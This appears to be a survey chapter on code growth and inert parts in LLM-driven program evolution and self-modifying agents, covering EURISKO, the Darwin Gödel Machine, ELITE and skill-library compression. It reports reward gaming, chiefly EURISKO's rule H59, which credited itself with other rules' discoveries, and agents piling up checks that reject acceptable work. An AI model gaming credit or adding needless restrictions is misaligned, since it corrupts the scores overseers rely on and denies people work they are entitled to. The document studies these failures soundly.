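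Reading the evolved code didn't always help, either. Late in the search, the best programs had comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". Kramár and colleagues found these ideas hard to understand and suspected they came from a prompt that had asked the model for a crazy idea nobody else would think of. A maintainer can investigate the explanation in such a comment, but the code it describes may work for some other reason or not at all.

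### Do programs need a long ancestry?

A program can inherit useless code only if it is derived from earlier programs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two simple methods. The first asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best, so no program inherits code from another. The second generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, regardless of score, and asks for a new batch.

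On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem, the separate programs matched or beat the more elaborate ShinkaEvolve on four, and the batches did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 generations on that budget. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. A second run might have changed some of these results, but it probably would not have shown a large advantage for ShinkaEvolve.

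How people set up a problem mattered more than which search method they used. One of the nine problems asks for the smallest possible upper limit in a mathematical inequality. Every method lowered the known limit from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that programs could explore a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. The advice in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found the best-known circle packing in three out of three runs with expert advice and in one out of three with minimal advice.

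These results make it harder to defend unexplained code in a winning program on the grounds that it took hundreds of generations to evolve, at least until someone has asked a model for the program directly. Long lineages may still be useful for some problems.

### Recording which parts changed

Most of these systems show the language model some earlier programs and their scores, and leave it to work out which changes helped. Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, record the changes explicitly. After each evaluation, ordinary code compares the new program with its parent and stores two things:

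```
changed parts = every function or named constant that differs
effect        = new program's measurements − parent's measurements
```

Later prompts include the ten most recent entries. When progress stalls, the system also compares programs with the seed, which shows what a lineage has gained or lost since the start.

Lin and colleagues tested this on programs that search a collection of documents and use a language model to put the best ones first. In one recorded edit, the model editing the program made three changes to its constants. It cut the number of documents retrieved from 100 to 50, enlarged the groups in which the program ranks them, and removed the constant that made those groups overlap. The score then fell from 0.3834 to 0.2847, but the score alone doesn't show which change caused the drop. The share of relevant documents retrieved also fell, probably because the program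 retrieved fewer documents. The quality of the ranking fell too, which could be due to either of the other changes or to the rewritten code around them.

The record therefore assigns credit to a set of parts, whereas an ablation would restore or remove them one at a time. The record needs no extra evaluations, and it seems to help. Across 12 datasets, programs from searches with the record scored 0.346 on held-out questions, compared with 0.323 for AdaEvolve, the system Lin and colleagues added it to. On ten of the datasets, searches with the record also reached AdaEvolve's final search score, after a median of 31 of the 100 iterations.

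The better programs also used more tokens, 71,800 per question, a third more than AdaEvolve's 53,700, because the score rewarded only accuracy. When Lin and colleagues included token use in the score, both methods produced programs that used far fewer tokens but were less accurate. The programs evolved with the record used 12,676 tokens and scored 0.305, while AdaEvolve's used 14,243 and scored 0.296. Like a size penalty in genetic programming, the new score favored dropping steps whose token use outweighed their contribution.

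### Code that engineers chose to read

Google DeepMind's report on AlphaEvolve shows that evolved code can be readable. Google used the system to find a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in its data centres, and the system produced a short function. The company preferred this function to a solution from deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. In the removal rule, this clarity lowers *M*, the upkeep, and probably *q*, the chance of an accident. An evaluator that measured only how well the jobs fitted would not have measured it.

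However, a short function is a favourable case. Liang and colleagues interviewed eight engineers and researchers while the participants explored a ShinkaEvolve search with 50 programs. All eight could read code well, but they felt overwhelmed and had trouble telling what strategy a program was using. Two of them found the model's own description of each edit the most useful information, but the interface made it easy to miss. An expert on the research team regularly pasted evolved programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was. That may be quicker than reading the code, but the expert then has another explanation to check.

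### How this growth differs from bloat

As in genetic programming, inert code doesn't lower a program's score in these newer searches unless the score accounts for size or the resources needed to run the program. But programs may grow for different reasons. Inert code can protect a program from damage by random crossover, though it offers much less protection against a language model's edits, which are targeted. It could even make a program more fragile, because language models use long inputs unevenly and a longer program contains more code they could misread.

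A language model can also remove code on purpose. It can recognize that y − y is zero, or delete a whole phase, as in the Heilbronn program. It can also be prompted to do so. The prompts in Lin and colleagues' searches suggest simplifying any program of more than 500 characters. But a language model can also misjudge code. It could delete the `carry` line from the opening summation program because the algebra seems to justify doing so, whereas random crossover might delete it by chance.

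The growth on mathematical tasks may not be bloat. Scores rose as the programs got longer, and some of the new code replaced a simple method with a better one. EvoTrace includes the source code and evaluator for each search, so researchers could delete the added functions from the winning programs, one at a time and in groups, and score the remaining code. For the contest problems, they would also need the private tests, because a part that seems to do nothing on the public tests may handle inputs that were not used in the search.

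## Agents that rewrite their own code and skills

In the searches that EvoTrace recorded, a language model edits one program after another, but the code that runs the search stays the same. A self-modifying agent can also edit its own instructions, its tools and the code that controls what it does next. If it keeps a part that nobody understands, that part can influence every later edit.

### A rule that signed other rules' discoveries

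Douglas Lenat described an early program of this kind, which he built at Stanford, in *EURISKO* (1983). EURISKO used *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, to look for new ideas in fields such as number theory, chip design and a war game about designing fleets. An earlier program of Lenat's had stalled, apparently because it couldn't find new heuristics for the new fields it uncovered. Lenat therefore made EURISKO store its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so that heuristics could create, change and score other heuristics.

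When each heuristic was a single block of code, automatic edits almost always produced useless rules or worse. Lenat split the heuristics into dozens of labelled slots, after which small edits usually produced a rule that at least made sense. One slot, Worth, held a score on a scale that went up to 1,000. The journalist George Johnson gives an example from the fleet game, in which EURISKO found that armour was a cheap defence against energy guns and lowered the guns' Worth from 500 to 100. Another slot, MyCreator, recorded who or what had made the concept. At first every MyCreator slot contained Lenat's name, but more and more came to contain the name of a heuristic.

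H59, one of the first rules that EURISKO made, soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat's group couldn't see why it was rated so highly until they watched it closely and found that whenever a highly valued conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

An invented scoring formula shows why this worked so well. Suppose that each discovery moves the Worth of every rule credited with it a tenth of the way towards the discovery's own Worth. A rule that starts at 500 and makes one discovery worth 900 rises to 540. A rule that adds its name to 20 such discoveries rises to about 851 without making any of them. It also never loses Worth through a poor conjecture, as a rule that made its own discoveries would, because it adds its name only to good ones.

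Deleting H59 would have exposed the fault, since the other rules would still have made the same conjectures. EURISKO rewarded a rule for having its name beside a success, without measuring what would be lost if the rule were removed. Most of the evaluators in the earlier cases just didn't penalize useless parts, but EURISKO's strongly favored keeping this one. The group found the problem hard to prevent. The rules could also have edited any new rule added to police the lists, so it is safer to keep the record in code that they can't change.

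EURISKO caught some bad rules by timing their tests. Each rule had a first test, meant to be quick, of whether it might apply, and a second, more thorough test of whether it did. Many times, the program found a machine-made rule whose first test took longer than its second. Lenat also let EURISKO edit the loop that chose its topics, tasks and rules, but reported that this "has always resulted in bugs".

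### An archive of agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), introduced in 2025, lets a coding agent edit its own source code and uses tests rather than proofs to evaluate the changes. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement.

Each DGM agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the program of prompts, tools and control logic around the model. Only the scaffold changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, describe the loop that DGM and its successors share, which runs roughly as follows:

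1. An archive starts with one agent.
2. The system draws a parent from the archive, with benchmark scores as a guide.
3. The parent receives the record of a task that it failed, and edits its own code to avoid similar failures.
4. The child attempts a set of benchmark tasks.
5. The child joins the archive with its results, and the parent stays there too.

Because older agents remain available, the search can branch from an agent that isn't the current best. A new tool might lower the score at first because the rest of the agent handles it badly, but a later edit could make it useful. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), rates an agent partly by how well its descendants do. Branching from weaker agents helps the search, but it also lets a lineage inherit an edit that was harmful when it was made, along with a later edit that compensates for it.

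Liu and colleagues identify a weakness in the third step, which is that a single failure can be an accident of one task. The same failure on several tasks is more likely to come from a fault in the agent. Suppose a task needs four parts of the agent to work and one of them is faulty. An editor who sees only that failure and picks one of the four at random is right a quarter of the time. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, including the faulty one, the chance rises to a half. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, a wrong pick can also damage a part that worked. They therefore let the editor compare failures across tasks, or compare two agents on the same task.

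Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, reran DGM and HGM alongside their own system, ELITE. All three started from the same agent, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model. DGM and HGM used 60 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro to guide the search. The finished agents then faced those 60 tasks again, as well as tasks from two other programming benchmarks that no system had used. The table gives averages over three runs:

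| Agent | Task attempts used to guide the search | Hours | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 810 | 43.2 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 800 | 15.7 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 0 | 4.9 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

On average, DGM's agents solved 16 more of the 60 tasks than the starting agent, but they did slightly worse than it on the other two benchmarks. Much of what they had inherited seems to have helped only with the tasks used to select it. The pattern was less clear in a single run with another language model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, where DGM gained 6 points on Verified and nothing on Polyglot.

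### Accepting edits without benchmark scores

ELITE chooses its edits by reading code. In each generation, the agent examines its own source code, proposes seven improvements and builds each one separately from the same parent. Simple scripts then check that each version compiles, has the required interfaces and changes only permitted files. The language model reads the versions that passed and looks for mechanisms that complement one another, overlap, conflict, are unfinished or are needlessly complicated. It then writes a new version of the parent that combines the compatible mechanisms. If this version also passes basic tests of its tools and main program, it replaces the parent.

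In one case, the combined agent used both a proposal that let it read a command's whole output and another that reported the command's exit code, which shows whether the command succeeded. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed, the integration step used the main mechanism from 25 of 41 eligible proposals.

Benchmark scores can't be used for this kind of sorting, because an agent with two mechanisms that do the same job may score exactly as well as an agent with only one of them. A reader can see the overlap, but can also approve a change that makes the agent worse. Of the five updates accepted in that run, the first raised the score on the 60 tasks from 60.0 to 81.7 per cent. The other four together added 5 points, or three tasks, though two of them lowered the score. ELITE was never given these scores, so nothing prompted it to undo the two harmful updates.

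To find out which parts of the method mattered, Ren's group changed them one at a time:

| Version of ELITE | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Keeps the child with the best benchmark score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Builds one proposal per generation | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Builds seven proposals together as one child | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
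| No validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The second row shows the same trade-off as DGM. Choosing by score gave the best result on the tasks that supplied the score but pushed Polyglot below the starting agent's 64 per cent. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single run. The last row is stronger evidence because it averages three runs. Without checks that the program still worked, the agent was worse after ten generations of self-improvement than when it started. ELITE therefore needs tests, even though it doesn't use benchmark scores.

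These ablations test the search method. None of them removes a single inherited edit from a finished agent, so they don't show which of the agent's mechanisms are needed, or whether later code depends on anything left by the two harmful updates. Such an experiment would be possible because the scaffold is ordinary source code. It would take 60 task attempts for each mechanism removed, and more to test mechanisms in groups.

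### How skill files grow

Many agents improve by writing *skills*, which are text instructions for a type of task, without changing their source code. They load the relevant skills when a similar task comes up. *SkillZip* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these skill files grow. It started with skills written by people for three benchmarks and let an existing system revise them in response to successes and failures. After five rounds, the files were 5.6 times their initial length for web search, 3.1 times for mathematics and 6.7 times for spreadsheets.

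An agent that edits its own skill file can fill it with repeated instructions even when each addition is sensible. It adds a warning when a tool fails, an example when an answer has the wrong format, and a list of steps when an unusual case goes well. Each edit deals with one case, and nobody reviews the whole file. After enough rounds, an instruction such as "never overwrite the source file" may appear in the introduction, in three branches of the procedure and in an example. Testing each edit won't necessarily prevent this, because a repeated warning may even raise the score if the agent had overlooked the first copy.

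A file that grows fivefold in five rounds grows by about 38 per cent a round, and at that rate it would be more than 170 times as long after 16 rounds. In a separate 16-round experiment on the mathematics tasks, the files grew to only 2.5 to 3.7 times their initial length. Growth can evidently slow once an agent has encountered most of the ways it can fail.

Long skills are a greater burden than dead code on a disk, because the agent has to read the whole file every time it uses the skill. But agents also performed better with the longer, evolved skills, scoring 0.570 on average across three language models and three benchmarks, compared with 0.525 with the original human-written ones. Going back to the short originals would have lost that improvement.

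### Compressing a skill

Bai's group developed SkillZip to shorten skill files without deciding which instructions are useful. A language model first breaks the skill into parts: when to use it, the steps, the tools required, the rules and the answer's format. An algorithm then looks for the shortest text that covers every part. If a passage is ambiguous, SkillZip copies it unchanged.

Suppose a 40-token procedure appears in three places, for a total of 120 tokens. Writing it once, with 8 tokens for a heading and 5 for each of three references, takes 63, so SkillZip would share it. A 10-token procedure that appears twice takes 20 tokens as it stands and 28 if shared, so SkillZip would keep both copies.

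SkillZip shortened the evolved skills by an average of 31.2 per cent. The shortened versions scored 0.577 on average, slightly above the 0.570 for the full versions, with better scores in five of nine comparisons and worse scores in four. About a third of the text was therefore repetition that the agents did not need. A file that grows fivefold and then shrinks by that much is still more than three times its original length.

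Bai and colleagues compared SkillZip with SkillReducer, a tool that tries out shortened skills on sample tasks and repairs them if they fail. SkillReducer removed only 9.2 per cent, and the average score fell to 0.544. One possible reason is that the sample tasks didn't use every instruction, so the tool couldn't detect the loss of the others. SkillZip protects a rare instruction even if no test uses it, provided the language model identified it as an instruction.

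The same protection also keeps useless instructions. Compression removes duplicates without checking whether the remaining copy is needed, so a warning about a tool that no longer exists will survive every compression if it appears only once, much as the ammonium chloride survived in the paint formula.

SkillZip also works better when it is applied early. In the 16-round experiment, files that it compressed from the first round ended at 1.6 to 1.9 times their initial length. With one of the models, files ended at 2.6 times their initial length when compression started at round 8, compared with 1.9 times when it started at round 1.

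### Deleting what the agent doesn't use

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested three other remedies on agents that make 50 or 100 attempts at the same machine-learning or programming problem. After each attempt, the agent can write down lessons as skills. The baseline kept all of them. *Deletion* removed a skill if the agent hadn't chosen it for five attempts in a row. *Merging* combined a new skill with an existing one if their meanings were very similar. *Promotion* turned skills that had contributed to an improvement into standing rules, which the agent saw every time.

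All three helped a little. Averaged over three models and two benchmarks, deletion improved results by 4.1 per cent, promotion by 3.0 and merging by 2.2. The deletion rule is strict, because a skill that is useful in one attempt out of ten has a 59 per cent chance of going unused for its first five attempts. The most selective model, gpt-6-sol, chose about one skill every two attempts, so at any time only about three of its older skills could have avoided deletion.

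Such a severe rule could work because the agent worked on one problem at a time and started each with an empty library. A lesson it had stopped using was unlikely to matter again. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the rule would work for an agent that keeps one library for years.

Another result suggests how to make deletion safer. Tam and colleagues also varied how the agent remembered past attempts, independently of its skills. Keeping a short note on every attempt, which the agent could expand into the full record, improved results by 8.6 per cent over a baseline that dropped the oldest attempts. Merging older attempts into a running summary improved them by only 0.3 per cent. The final system deletes unused skills but keeps the expandable history. If a deleted skill turns out to matter, the agent can still look up the attempt it came from, as a programmer can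 recover deleted code from version control.

### Losing earlier abilities

An agent whose tasks change faces a risk that Tam's experiment avoided. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a skill library of limited size and had them learn algebra, then geometry, then number theory. The ordinary version of the agent deleted its least-used skills when the library was full. As new skills gradually took up more of the library, the agents used fewer of the old ones and got worse at algebra.

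A second version merged related skills to make room and protected those that had often been useful before. These are the scores after all three stages:

| Model and type of library | Algebra | Geometry | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, ordinary | 84.3% | 58.9% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, protected | 85.9% | 59.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary | 82.6% | 50.8% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, protected | 84.4% | 51.1% | 76.1% |

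The differences are small, and the largest are in number theory, the subject the agents had just learned. Forgetting can't explain those, so the protected version must have had some other advantage, perhaps a better-organised library. The small decline in algebra is better evidence that deletion erased something useful. Usage was a poor guide to which skills to keep once the questions changed, because an algebra skill gets no use while the agent is studying geometry.

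Additions can damage old abilities too. Yu and colleagues also had agents revise their *workflow*, the sequence of steps they follow, while learning difficult customer-service tasks. The agents kept adding checks. Each check was reasonable, because an early mistake in a long task can spoil everything after it, but together they made the workflow reject acceptable actions and give up on cases it could have saved. For example, if each check wrongly stops 3 per cent of good runs, ten independent checks will stop about 26 per cent.

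When GPT-5.1 rewrote the workflow, the final version solved 41.8 per cent of simple tasks. A version that had to preserve the original workflow's main features grew more slowly and solved 52.8 per cent. It also solved more of the difficult tasks, 33.4 per cent against 23.9 per cent, so the extra steps in the unconstrained version weren't needed for harder work.

A third experiment protected parts without anyone having to know what they did. As a language model trained on one medical subject after another, the researchers estimated how important each weight had been for the earlier subjects and added a penalty for changing it:

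```
penalty = ½ × sum of [ importance × (new weight − old weight)² ]
```

Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the penalty if the weight's importance is 10, and 0.0005 if its importance is 0.1. Training therefore mostly changes the weights whose movement does the least harm to old abilities. Accuracy was higher with the penalty in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. But the importance estimate depends on the earlier data, so a weight that matters only in cases missing from that data gets little protection.

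### Skills that experience can contradict

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to check whether a skill is right, which SkillZip, deletion and merging don't do. It attaches a *contract* to each skill, stating when the skill applies and what an observer should see if the agent follows it. Like the software contracts proposed after the Ariane 5 accident, these contracts record the conditions on which a part depends.

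Suppose a skill for heating food in a simulated kitchen has a contract that requires a microwave. The contract is too strict if an agent succeeds by using the stove, and it may be missing a condition if an agent follows every step and still fails. A language model then proposes a revision, and Skill-V tests it on stored records of past attempts. The new contract must match the actual outcomes at least as often as the old one, reject no more of the successes, and be at least as accurate when successes and failures are given equal weight.

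Skill-V's agents completed 95.3 per cent of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, but only 75.0 per cent when this test was removed. Without the test, the system accepted 46 revisions instead of 10, and nine of the 46 made a contract agree less well with past outcomes. Part of the 20-point gap could be chance, because the agents and their libraries trained together and each version therefore needed its own training run.

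A library that added skills without ever revising the old ones scored 68.8 per cent, lower than the 73.4 per cent for a library that never changed. But large libraries can still do well. Skill1, a rival system, filled its library with 5,000 skills and completed 97.5 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks, while Skill-V completed 95.3 per cent with roughly 200 skills. On a simulated shopping site, Skill-V did better, with 85.9 per cent to Skill1's 82.9 per cent. The main argument for the small library is that people can read and correct it.

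DGM's benchmark lets an edit trade losses on some tasks for gains on others. If a DGM child gains five tasks and loses three, its score rises by two tasks and the total doesn't show the three losses. Skill-V tests each contract on that skill's own record, so a gain in one skill can't hide a loss in another. ELITE has no such record of outcomes and relies on the reader to notice a loss. Skill-V stores only a limited number of past attempts for each skill, so a revision could still break behaviour that was useful under conditions no longer in the store.

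### Reusing a skill without checking that it fits

An agent can also do harm by using a sound skill in the wrong situation. Agents usually find skills by comparing the meaning of the task with that of each skill's description, but instructions for cooling an apple and for heating one are very similar by this measure. When Ma and colleagues relied on this comparison alone, success on ALFWorld was 71.9 per cent. Checking the conditions in the contracts raised it to 89.1, and having a language model judge whether each skill fitted the task raised it to 95.3. During training, that model confidently rejected 29.6 per cent of the skills the search had found.

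Stored memories cause similar trouble when new ones crowd out or compete with reliable older ones. Yu's group reduced the resulting loss on earlier tasks from an average of 2.3 per cent to 0.7 per cent by protecting memories with a good record and leaving the rest open to change. They also cite Shao and others, who documented that agents can become less safe as they modify themselves. Success rates on household tasks or algebra problems wouldn't show this change.
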